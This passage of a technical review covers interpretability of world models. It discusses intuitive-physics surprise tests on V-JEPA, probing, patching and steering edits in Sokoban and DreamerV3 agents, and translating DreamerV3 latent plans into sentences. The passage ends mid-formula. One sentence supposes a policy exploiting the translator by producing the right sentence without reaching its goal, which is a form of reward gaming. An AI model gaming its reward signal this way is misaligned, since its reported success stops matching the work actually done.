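Each scene comes as four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In one pair of clips, a brick stands in the way, so the ball should bounce off it, and rolling straight through is impossible. In the other pair, there is no brick, so the ball should roll straight on, and a sudden change of direction is impossible. The same movement is therefore possible in one pair and impossible in the other. A model whose surprise depended only on the ball's path would get one pair right and the other wrong, and score exactly 50%.

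| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The main-set scores are each model's best from about a dozen runs with different settings, so the real gap between models and people is probably a little wider. The scores are from mid-2025 and don't cover newer models, which matters most for the language models.

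V-JEPA's score may have dropped from 98.3% to 53.8% because the model lacks the memory for these scenes, knowledge of the physics, or both. The clips last about ten seconds and hide objects for longer than earlier benchmarks did, while the predictive models process 16 frames at a time. Lowering the frame rate fits more of the clip into those frames but makes the motion jerky. Camera motion alone doesn't explain the drop, because scores were also near chance with a fixed camera.

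### High surprise without a violation

The surprise score rests on the assumption that if a model's predictions capture physical principles, plausible videos should produce less surprise than implausible ones (*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, 2025). In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) found that the score also responds to things other than physical plausibility.

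In the clearest experiment, a sphere falls toward either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and falling further is possible only with the opening. Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings. With the platform, this means the error was higher when the sphere landed normally than when it passed through solid matter. The error depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether the movement was physically possible. An experimenter who tested only the opening would have missed this and reported a success, because there the higher error for stopping looks like knowledge of gravity.

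Hristov and colleagues then set a threshold using separate scenes and flagged every clip above it as impossible. Accuracy was 80.7% over openings but 27.1% on platforms, and 53.9% overall. The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every normal landing.

Appearance also affects the score. In videos from another physics benchmark, Physion++, V-JEPA 2's error was usually higher when a single frame was repeated throughout a window than for the original moving scene. Shifting the colours of a whole window lowered the error, although nothing physical had changed. In this second experiment, the encoder processed the future frames together with the past ones, so the results don't measure forecasting alone.

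To find out whether V-JEPA 2 lacked the information entirely, Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on IntPhys 2 clips and tested them on separate scenes. The probes told possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They identified which of four appearances a clip had, such as a changed hue, with 97.7% accuracy, where chance is 25%. The two tasks differ too much for these figures to measure how much of each kind of information the model holds. The physics score is low but probably real, since probes on VideoMAE2 and on simple colour statistics stayed at about 50%. On clips with their original colours alone, however, the physics score fell to 54.8%, and its advantage over colour statistics was no longer clear.

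World models that take actions as input can also be tested by giving them the wrong action. Hristov and colleagues did this with three models, including LeWorldModel, while keeping the observed outcome fixed. The error rose in all three, so their predictions depend on the action, but it also rose when only the colours changed. This sensitivity to colour matters for a test by Maes and colleagues, who teleported objects in three of LeWorldModel's environments and found higher surprise than in undisturbed episodes. A teleported object changes the picture as well as breaking a physical rule, so the test needs a comparison in which only the appearance changes. Maes and colleagues included one by making objects change colour abruptly.

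A positive result therefore supports a claim about a class of events under the conditions tested. V-JEPA's surprise is higher when an object vanishes in a short simulated clip than when it doesn't. This is a real regularity in its predictions, but it doesn't show that the model has a general theory of physics from which it could also work out that a sphere can't fall through a platform. To support even the narrower claim, an experimenter should include scenes in which the same movement is possible in one setting and impossible in another, and report the results for each setting separately. Colour changes with no physical effect should produce little extra surprise.

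*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most evaluations average prediction error over large parts of the image or long stretches of time, so a high surprise score may come from something unrelated elsewhere in the scene. The paper marks where and when the violation becomes visible and measures prediction error only there.

### Physics in the middle layers

Surprise depends on the outputs of the encoder and predictor, but information can be present in earlier layers. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to separate possible from impossible clips in the original IntPhys. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, then jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, at nearly the same relative depth in all three model sizes. It peaked in the middle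 third and declined toward the output.

These scores are much higher than the 58% on IntPhys 2, which again suggests that the older benchmark is far easier. Scores also depend on the details of the method. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) used the same IntPhys dataset, but its probes peaked at 70.1%.

Joseph and colleagues tested whether the middle layers also work best for the violation-of-expectation test by training a new predictor on each layer of the Large encoder. Predictors trained on the middle third of the layers did best. The researchers suggest that the last layers are adapted to the training objective and may not preserve information about individual objects. But predictors trained on the earliest layer also did well, although probes on that layer had failed. A new predictor can evidently learn some of the physics itself, so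 the results depend on both the encoder and the predictor.

The probes that detect impossible events may be picking up information about a scene's coherence over time, with physics as one case of it. Probes could read a moving ball's speed from the first layers, but they could read its direction only at the depth where impossible events also became detectable. Probes for shuffled frames improved at a similar depth, while probes for counting objects or classifying still images showed no such jump. When Joseph and colleagues stopped the attention heads at this depth from combining information across nearby moments, the IntPhys probe's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while image classification fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

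Joseph and colleagues also tested whether the model reuses its representation of direction to recognise impossible events, as a physics engine would reuse a variable. The probes for direction and the probes for impossible events read parts of the latent space that overlapped no more than random parts of the same size. They conclude that the model has separate representations for separate tasks. The evidence supports this but doesn't prove it, because a network could use direction to compute whether an event is impossible and then store the result elsewhere. Their attempts to change the represented direction required editing dozens of dimensions at once.

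### Objects that the predictor loses

A model can track a ball while it is visible and still not represent it once it is hidden. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested for this difference directly. They rendered pairs of scenes in which a ball moves along a row and then either continues or vanishes. From that moment on, they withheld the ball's path from V-JEPA 2's encoder, leaving the rest of the scene visible, and had the predictor fill in the missing latent states $\hat z$. Then they compared the result with the encoder's latent states for the two versions of the scene:

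$$
e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}
$$

A positive $e$ means the prediction is closer to the scene that still contains the ball. This is a violation-of-expectation test limited to the hidden region, with a separate result for each 0.27-second interval.

The middle-sized V-JEPA 2's prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at the first time step and in none at the second. A larger model did little better. When the ball had stopped moving before it disappeared, the predictions kept it in 41% of cases on average, whereas copying the last visible state would have kept it in 97–98%.

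The average $e$ fell only from 0.014 to −0.030 between the first two steps, and stayed above the −0.094 that Xie and Alanwar measured at the second step for scenes that never contained a ball. So a trace of the ball remains in the prediction, but it is too weak to change the outcome of the comparison. The result also depends on how much of the scene is visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the surroundings as well, as in V-JEPA's training, the middle-sized model kept the ball in its prediction for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost it quickly. With plenty of visible surroundings, the predictor seems to fill the hidden region from what is next to it at that moment and to make little use of what was there before.

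The encoder does much better. After a box closed over the ball, a probe on the encoder's states still identified what was inside with at least 91% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder's probe detected the ball in the predictor's output in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. Someone who probed only the encoded states would conclude that the model keeps track of hidden objects, even though those objects would be missing from its imagined rollouts. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that plans robot actions, so it may behave differently.

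The same V-JEPA 2 model scores 84.2% on IntPhys. This may be because it receives only two frames of context there and predicts the next 14. If the object is visible in those two frames, the predictor can keep it in its predictions without having to retain information from before it was hidden. Garrido and colleagues suggested this explanation for why short contexts tend to work best, but did not test it.

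Retraining gives further evidence that IntPhys measures something other than how well a model represents hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor for 3,000 steps on simulated containers. The retrained model kept the ball in the closed box in 100% of scenes, up from 5%, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But similar training without any containers also raised the IntPhys score, so a higher score is weak evidence that a model has become better at representing hidden objects.

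### Video generators whose output hides what they encode

Video diffusion models often produce motion that breaks physical rules, but their internal states can still contain the information needed to recognise such errors. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of three such models, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, to separate physically possible clips from impossible ones. On two benchmarks, these probes matched and often beat probes trained on V-JEPA-style encoders.

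*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) shows that a video generator's states contain information about physical plausibility before the video is finished. Linear probes could predict how physically plausible people would find a clip, most clearly from the middle layers while the clip was still very noisy. The probes also worked among clips from a single generator, so they were not just recognising which model had made a clip. Running several generations in parallel and dropping those with low scores early on made the resulting videos more plausible, which suggests that ordinary generation does not fully use this information.

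As with other probes, these scores don't show whether the generator uses the information. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested this for the direction in which an object rolls. Adding what the probe had learned about direction to the model's internal states could change the motion in the generated video.

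## Editing a latent state to see what the agent's choice depends on

Probes show what a latent state contains, but not which parts of it the policy uses. If a state holds the position of a ball and the brightness of the sky, and the policy moves a paddle according to the ball's position alone, probes can recover both numbers perfectly. Editing each number separately shows that only the ball's position affects the paddle.

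Real latent states mix variables and spread each one over many numbers, so it is hard to change one variable without changing others. Any large enough edit will also disturb the network's output, whichever variable it was meant to change. An inspector therefore has to show that the edit changed the intended variable and that other edits of the same size don't have the same effect.

### Making an edit and replaying the rollout

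1. Record the latent state at the moment of interest, along with the actions and random draws that follow.
2. Choose an edit, either a direction in latent space or a state from a contrasting situation.
3. Overwrite the state and run the transition model forward with the same actions and random draws.
4. Compare the edited and unedited predictions, using a decoder, a probe or the reward predictor.
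5. Give the edited state to the policy and compare the action probabilities. If the agent plans, run its search again from the edited state.

There are three common ways to edit a state $z$:

$$
\text{steering: } z' = z + \alpha \hat w \qquad \text{ablation: } z' = z - (\hat w^\top z)\,\hat w \qquad \text{patching: } z' = z^{*}
$$

Here $\hat w$ is a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the size of the edit. Steering moves the state along this direction, and ablation removes the state's component along it. Patching replaces all or part of the state with $z^*$, the corresponding values from another situation.

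The random draws have to match because rollouts differ without any edit, as the IRIS rollouts of KungFuMaster did.

Steps 4 and 5 can give different results. For example, an edit to the sky in a DreamerV3 state may change the decoded picture but not the action. An edit can change DreamerV3's action without any rollout, but it can change LeWorldModel's action only through the rollouts that the planner starts from the edited state.

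### Patching one run into another

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a network into another and measures how much of the first run's behaviour reappears. Suppose an agent has seen lava and then turned its back on it. In this "clean" run, it walks forward with probability 0.90. In a "corrupted" run, there was never any lava, the frame it now sees is the same, and it walks forward with probability 0.10. The inspector repeats the corrupted run but replaces the recurrent state $h$ with the one from the clean run, and the probability rises to 0.70. The recovery rate is

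$$
\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.75 .
$$

Copying $h$ restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs. The rest depends on something the patch left out, such as the stochastic state $z$.

Recovery rates for different parts need not add up to 1. Patching $h$ or $z$ alone gives 1 if each carries a trace of the lava and either is enough, but 0 if the actor needs both. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found an extreme case in a language model that moves through a grid. Patching in a single layer from a run with a different agent or goal position never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts, but patching all the layers at once always did. An edit at one place that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the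 agent ignores the information.

Most patching software is built for language models, which have no environment steps or imagined rollouts. WorldModelLens, the software by Challagundla and colleagues, requires each model to implement four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, supply an initial state and draw a sample. The interface also lists which optional parts the model has, such as a decoder or an actor. An analysis written for this interface should then run on any model that implements it. The software can record every internal state by name and time step, overwrite any of them, and replay the episode to show how the predicted future changes. It clips the recovery rates it reports to between 0 and 1, which hides patches that push the output the wrong way. If the patched probability in the lava example were 0.02, the true recovery rate would be −0.10, but the software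 would report 0.

WorldModelLens has adapters for nine kinds of model, including three generations of Dreamer, TD-MPC2, IRIS and I-JEPA. Challagundla and colleagues demonstrate it only on I-JEPA, which takes no actions and has no policy. In their case study, they find little agreement between the image patches that I-JEPA's predictor attends to and those that a gradient-based method scores as important. The study doesn't include a patching experiment.

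The paper therefore offers no evidence about what any agent's choice depends on. The IRIS adapter has no actor, so it can show how an edit changes a prediction but not how it changes an action. Some adapters re-implement an architecture instead of loading the published weights, so their results would not describe the published agent. Challagundla and colleagues call the software an alpha version.

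### Zhang's edits of IRIS

Zhang edited IRIS while it predicted frames of Breakout by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the probe directions for the paddle and ball to the hidden states in layer 5 of the transformer. Zhang then measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after each edit. The divergence increased with the size of the edit, with a correlation of at least 0.96. At $\alpha = 40$, it was 0.033 nats for edits along the paddle direction and 0.002 for the ball, a ratio of about 16. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, and suggests that it relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's.

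The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. For a small edit along any direction $u$ of length 1,

$$
\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h + \alpha u)\,\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, u^\top F u ,
$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predictions are to the hidden state. The quantity $u^\top F u$ is never negative. Unless it is exactly zero, the divergence grows with the square of the edit. If the edit sizes are evenly spaced from zero upward, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is about 0.97. A random direction could therefore produce the same correlation that Zhang reports. What would set a meaningful direction apart is a larger effect than random directions of the same length, and Zhang doesn't report that comparison.

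The ratio of 16 is also hard to interpret. Both edits move the hidden state by the same distance, but they may not move the paddle and the ball by the same number of pixels. An edit of size $\alpha$ changes the probe's reading by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the probe's original weight vector, which can differ between the two probes. It would be fairer to choose edits that move each object by the same number of pixels. The paddle also covers more of the picture, so moving it changes more of what the model has to predict.

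The KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change or which object caused it, so it would also rise if an edit to the ball's position removed some bricks. Applying the same probe again can't confirm that the ball moved, because the probe's reading changes by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ whatever the model does next. The inspector needs to decode the next predicted frame or apply a separately trained probe later in the computation.

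Both effects are much smaller than those in Zhang's other experiment, which replaced one of the 16 image tokens at a time. Replacing the token that covers the score and some bricks gave a divergence above 1 nat and changed about half of the predicted tokens. That is at least 30 times the effect of the paddle edit. Zhang calls editing along a single direction a coarse intervention.

### Controls for size and for side effects

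*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows why edits to an agent's state should be compared with random edits. A probe on an agent's internal states predicted how strongly it favoured one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But when the experimenters steered the states along a direction associated with a target action, the agent chose that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with random directions of the same length. Replacing the whole state over the last dozen or so reasoning tokens with the state from another run redirected the agent in 20.8% of cases, so the state did influence the action.

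A random control edit has to remove as much of the signal as the real edit does. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions about video using V-JEPA features. Removing the 24 dimensions that carry speed cut its accuracy on unseen combinations of speeds from 98.9% to 65.7%. An ordinary random set of 24 dimensions is a poor control because it contains only about a seventh as much of the features' energy (their squared length). Removing random dimensions with the same energy as the speed dimensions left accuracy at 97.2%, so the loss came from removing speed, not just from removing a large part of the signal.

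A second control is to check which variables the edit changed. The blogger orikabeli did this for LeWorldModel in PushT in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, using five small networks to estimate the pushing arm's position and the block's position and angle from the latent state. Orikabeli measured an edit's selectivity by comparing the shift in the intended variable with the shift in the others.

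Steering along a probe direction moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels and left the scene coherent. Patching also worked, but only when the donor frame had the same block angle as the edited frame. Otherwise the patch also brought in the donor's angle, and the method appeared to fail. With matched angles, moving the arm left had a selectivity of 5.49.

No method moved the block cleanly. Every edit that shifted it sideways shifted the arm nearly as much. orikabeli suggests that the encoder never had to separate the two because the block never moves on its own in the training data. This is plausible but untested. The encoder receives one frame at a time, so the explanation depends on whether the positions of the arm and block are related across frames, which is a weaker condition than their moving together. orikabeli proposes training on frames with independently placed objects, which would test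 the explanation.

Editing also failed in layers where probing succeeded. A probe could read the block's horizontal position from the first of the encoder's 12 layers with an $R^2$ of 0.73, but the edits' selectivity stayed near the random level through layer 9 and jumped at layer 10. The experiment was informal and used only ten frames, and orikabeli didn't test whether the edits changed a rollout or a planner's choice.

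### Motion direction in V-JEPA 2

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, includes the comparison with random latent directions that Zhang's experiment lacks. It studied how a frozen 24-layer V-JEPA 2 encoder represents the direction in which objects move, using 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. Probes identified the motion direction with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. The paper then applied three kinds of intervention with four matched controls. At layer 7, ablating the part of the latent space that carries motion direction had 43 times the effect of ablating random latent directions.

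The ratio was 54 in a larger V-JEPA 2 model, but only 5.3 on Kinetics, a collection of real videos. On those videos, the method separated direction from the rest of the state less well, though still much better than chance. These ratios are stronger evidence than Zhang's correlation because they compare the effect with that of a general disturbance. But they were measured in an encoder without a policy, so they don't show that an agent would act differently after the edit.

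Direction took up 57% of the latent dimensions, about 580 of 1,024, so it is a poor fit for the idea of a single value that an inspector can adjust. Joseph and colleagues found the same spread with a different method. They trained a probe for direction, removed the dimension it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until probes performed at chance. This took roughly 40 to 50 rounds for direction and about 20 for telling possible from impossible events.

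They then tried to change the direction that a probe decodes from the state. Steering along one probe direction at layer 8 left an average error of more than 80 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. Steering along all the probe directions reduced the error to below 0.5 degrees. They measured the decoded direction, not a predicted video or an action, so the result mainly shows how many copies of the information an edit has to reach. For example, if a later layer averages 40 copies of a variable, moving one copy by 40 pixels moves the average by one pixel.

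Editing a single direction can have an effect even when the latent state encodes the same variable in many directions. orikabeli found about 21 independent directions for the arm's position in LeWorldModel, and steering along the main one was enough to move the arm. But a single edit can also fail because the other directions still carry the variable, so an inspector who sees no effect should try a larger set before concluding that the network doesn't use it.

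### Edits that produce impossible states

An edit can change an agent's behaviour by creating a state unlike any the agent's networks received in training. Suppose a state stores the angle of a pole as its sine and cosine, whose squares always add up to 1. If the cosine is 0.9 and an edit raises the sine to 0.9, the squares add up to 1.62, which matches no angle. The policy will still output an action, but that action isn't evidence of how the policy responds to angles.

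World-model states contain many such constraints, and few are known. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) reports that a recurrent state-space model, the type that Dreamer uses, entangles variables across its latent dimensions, so changing one number can change several variables. DreamerV3 also constrains which values of $h$ and $z$ occur together, because its encoder computes $z$ partly from $h$. Replacing $h$ with its value from another scene while keeping $z$ can therefore create a pair that never occurs. The lava example avoids much of this problem because both runs end on the same frame.

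In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden states of OpenVLA, a robot policy built on a language model, with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder and made no other change. At layer 16, the reconstructions captured 99.9% of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 68% to 0%. Failed attempts typically ended with the robot hardly moving. The same procedure barely affected another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, which kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer tested.

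Jin and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is more fragile because it chooses each action from a fixed set of discrete values. A small error can select a different value, and the errors build up as the robot moves. An inspector who edited one feature of OpenVLA by this route would see the robot fail and might credit the feature, although the reconstruction alone was enough to cause the failure. Jin and colleagues avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes to the reconstruction:

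$$
h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(u') - \mathrm{Dec}(u),
$$

where $u$ is the autoencoder's code for the state, $u'$ is the edited code, and $\mathrm{Dec}$ turns a code back into a hidden state. If the inspector changes nothing, $h'$ equals $h$ exactly.

WorldModelLens includes a score for unusual states, the Mahalanobis distance

$$
d_M(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)},
$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of ordinary latent states. A high score is a good reason to discard an edit, but a low one isn't enough to accept it. If the pole's angles are spread evenly around the circle, the average sine and cosine are both zero. Setting both to zero gives the lowest possible distance, even though no angle has a sine and cosine of zero.

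The score can also miss large edits in high dimensions. LeWorldModel's training pushes its 192-number states toward a standard Gaussian, for which the typical distance is $\sqrt{192} \approx 13.9$. Moving such a state by five standard deviations along one direction usually raises the distance only to about $\sqrt{217} \approx 14.7$, which is above the typical distance by little more than one standard deviation of the distance. An inspector should therefore also check the value along the edited direction and keep the edit no larger than the differences found between real situations.

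### Changing a plan in Sokoban

The best evidence that edits can predictably change an agent's choices comes from an agent without a world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The network has three recurrent layers and updates them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square.

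Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the agent's memory to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". They did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the agent's memory held information about its future moves in a form that a linear probe could read. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate with each internal update, as they would if the agent were refining a plan.

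To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without edits, the agent took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They repeated the first edit at every step and stopped the second once the agent had made the intended move. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

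The control used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five sets of probes, with standard deviations for the controls.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
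| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors worked much better, but the random ones sometimes diverted the agent too. Success rates for the five random sets in layer 3 averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one set must have diverted the agent in over two thirds of the levels. Apparently, disturbing the memory of the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the added vector represents. The layer 3 result for boxes is the most convincing because the random vectors rarely worked there and the trained ones succeeded four times in five.

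The edits also changed the rest of the plan. Bush and colleagues marked only the start of the long route, but in their examples the decoded arrows followed that route to the end. This is hard to explain if the vectors only triggered a single move. In further experiments, similar edits steered the agent toward solutions to levels it normally failed.

These edits were easier to design than edits to a DreamerV3 state would be. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, and its memory has a separate place for each square, so Bush and colleagues knew where to add each vector. DreamerV3's recurrent state isn't divided up by location in this way. Like DreamerV3's actor, the Sokoban agent chooses moves without running a separate model forward, so an agent that does no rollout when it chooses may still have a plan in its recurrent state.

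*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that changing less structured memories affected behaviour, again in policies without a world model. Its agents normally needed about 250 steps to settle into successful behaviour, but only about 50 when they started with a memory state from an agent that had already settled. Randomising the dimensions of that state most closely linked to behaviour raised this back to about 250.

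### What remains untested in Dreamer

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edited the latent states of three world models, DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM, and followed the effects through imagined rollouts. Each model received real frames and predicted four steps on its own, then eight more after a single edit to its latent state. The edited and unedited rollouts used the same actions and random draws.

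One edit, a patch, replaced part of the model's prediction with the version computed from the real observation. In DreamerV3, it replaced the dynamics predictor's output. Other methods had to estimate a correction without the real frame. The table shows how much three edits improved DreamerV3's predictions, in percentage points on each task's own accuracy score. The first figure is for the edited step, and the second is the average over the next eight steps.

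| Edit | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from the real observation | +2.71, then +1.24 | +0.52, then +0.92 | +1.06, then +1.20 |
| Correction computed by inverting a probe | +0.28, then +0.19 | −0.16, then −0.03 | +0.03, then −0.07 |
| Learned correction within a few directions | −0.21, then −0.12 | +2.57, then +3.22 | +0.07, then +0.30 |

The patch helped in all three tasks, so this part of the state affects later predictions. The probe-based edit had almost no effect, even though it used the same variables that Yao and colleagues used to score the predictions. Being able to read a variable was again not enough to edit it well. Learned corrections also often failed on new episodes. Of the 90 combinations of model, task and method for estimating a correction, 25 improved predictions on validation data but made them worse on test data.

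Yao and colleagues also traced how DreamerV3 carries an edit forward. After the edited step, they reset either the stochastic state $\hat z$ or the recurrent state $h$ to its unedited value. Resetting $\hat z$ left most of the later effect in place, while resetting $h$ removed it. The edit, which entered through $\hat z$, therefore persisted through $h$, so anyone who wants to change what the agent remembers has to check that the edit reached $h$.

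These experiments fixed the actions in advance, so they measure predictions, not choices. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have edited the latent state of a Dreamer-type agent, compared the edit with random edits of equal size, and measured which action the agent then chooses. Showing that a DreamerV3 agent avoids lava because its state records lava would still require such a test.

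The lava example suggests how to run a patching experiment. The inspector would collect pairs of episodes that end on the same frame, one with lava behind the agent and one without, and patch $h$ from the first into the second. As controls, the inspector would use patches that change $h$ by the same distance but come from pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a distant tree. To check that the patch transferred information about the lava, the inspector would roll the model forward with actions that turn the agent around, and decode the result. If lava appears in the decoded image but the actor's choice stays the same, the state encodes the lava but that choice doesn't depend on it. If the choice changes but no lava appears, the patch probably altered something else.

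## Translating latent plans into sentences

Decoding a 16-step rollout produces 16 images that an inspector must still interpret. A translator network instead turns the latent states directly into a sentence, such as "the agent collects wood and then places a table". Barker and Leonetti (2026) built one for DreamerV3, called Somniloquy, in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*.

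### Where the training sentences come from

Latent states come without descriptions, so Barker and Leonetti wrote a narrator for each environment, a set of rules that takes the simulator's true state at each step and prints sentences describing what the agent did and what changed. They used the narrators only in training, and the world model never receives the true states as input. People or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) could write the sentences instead.

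Each training example pairs 16 consecutive latent states from recorded play with the narrator's sentence for the same steps. A linear layer $E$ converts each state $s_m$ into a vector, a transformer encoder processes the sequence, and a transformer decoder outputs the sentence one word at a time:

$$
\epsilon = T_{\text{enc}}\big(E(s_0), \dots, E(s_{15})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}} = -\sum_n \ln T_{\text{dec}}\big(l_n \mid \epsilon,\ l_{<n}\big)
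$$

Here $l_n$ is the $n$th word of the narrator's sentence and $l_{<n}$ are the words before it. If the translator gives the correct word a probability of 0.8, that word adds 0.22 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30. During training the decoder receives the narrator's earlier words, but after training it receives only the words it has generated, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the sentence.

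To describe a plan, Somniloquy starts from a real state, uses the actor and transition model to generate 16 imagined steps, and translates the result. The translator was trained on encoded states but receives predicted ones here, and the two may differ, as with a post-hoc decoder. On the other hand, because it was not trained on predicted states, it could not learn to correct the transition model's errors.

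Barker and Leonetti call these rollouts plans, but DreamerV3 acts without using rollouts. A sentence translated from a rollout therefore describes only what the actor would do if the world developed as the model predicts.

### Reading a model or reshaping it

The translation loss can train the translator alone, or it can also change the world model. In the second case, Barker and Leonetti add it to the world model's own loss:

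$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} + \beta_{\text{trans}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}}
$$

They set Somniloquy's default $\beta_{\text{trans}}$ to 10, which made the translation term about as large as the reconstruction term. For comparison, they also trained versions with a stop-gradient on the latent states, which keeps the translation loss from changing the world model.

With the stop-gradient, the translator works like a probe that outputs sentences. It can use only what DreamerV3 would have stored anyway, so a correct sentence is evidence about an ordinary DreamerV3 agent. Without the stop-gradient, training rewards the world model for storing whatever the narrator mentions, in a form the translator can use. The resulting agent may be easier to inspect, but its sentences don't show what an ordinary DreamerV3 agent would have stored.

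In Barker and Leonetti's tests, translations were about equally good whether or not the loss was let through to reshape the agent, so DreamerV3's states apparently already held most of what the narrators described. The reshaped agent also appeared to earn higher and steadier rewards in a simulated kitchen, one of the two deterministic environments, but there was no significant difference in the other. This gives engineers some reason to let the loss through when designing a new agent, though it has to be blocked when inspecting a finished one.

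### Comparing the sentence with the executed plan

Nobody knows the correct description of a latent plan, so Barker and Leonetti executed the plan in the simulator and used the narrator's description of what happened as the reference for judging the plan's translation. In a deterministic environment with an accurate world model, the two descriptions should match.

They measured the match with BLEU-4, a score from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1:

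$$
\text{BLEU-4} = B\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}
$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $B$ penalises translations that are too short.

Their tests used five training runs in each of two environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. AI2-THOR simulates a kitchen, where the agent earned a reward the first time it picked up each object. The score stayed high throughout training in Crafter, even as the agent's latent states and policy changed, but it was lower and more variable in AI2-THOR.

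Crafter normally generates a new world for each episode, but Barker and Leonetti used one world throughout each run to remove this source of randomness. The high scores therefore apply to places the model had seen many times. Barker and Leonetti also plot no simple baseline, such as always giving the narrator's most common sentence, so it is hard to know how much of the score comes from standard phrasing.

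BLEU-4 also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. Suppose the narrator's description is "the agent collects wood walks north twice and then steps onto grass". A translation that replaces "wood" with "stone" scores 0.73, because the wrong word breaks many of the longer word sequences. A translation that replaces "grass" with "lava" scores higher, at 0.90, because the last word belongs to only one sequence of each length.

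Barker and Leonetti also used translations as a training signal, which is a harder test of the translations. They trained a world model on 50,000 steps of random actions in a small room, froze it, and trained four policies inside it. Each policy earned its reward when the translation of its rollout first contained its goal, such as going to the red key. A policy could have exploited the translator by finding latent states that produce the right sentence without reaching the key. But after 100 updates, all four policies reached their objects in every test episode in the real environment. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the room was always the same.

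### Translating random outcomes

When the environment is random, a correct translation can differ from what happens next. Barker and Leonetti therefore tested whether the translations had the right frequencies. They built a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random, and sampled 30 plans from each starting state. For each teleporter, they compared the share of translations that named each destination, $q_i$, with the true probability $p_i$, using the total variation distance:

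$$
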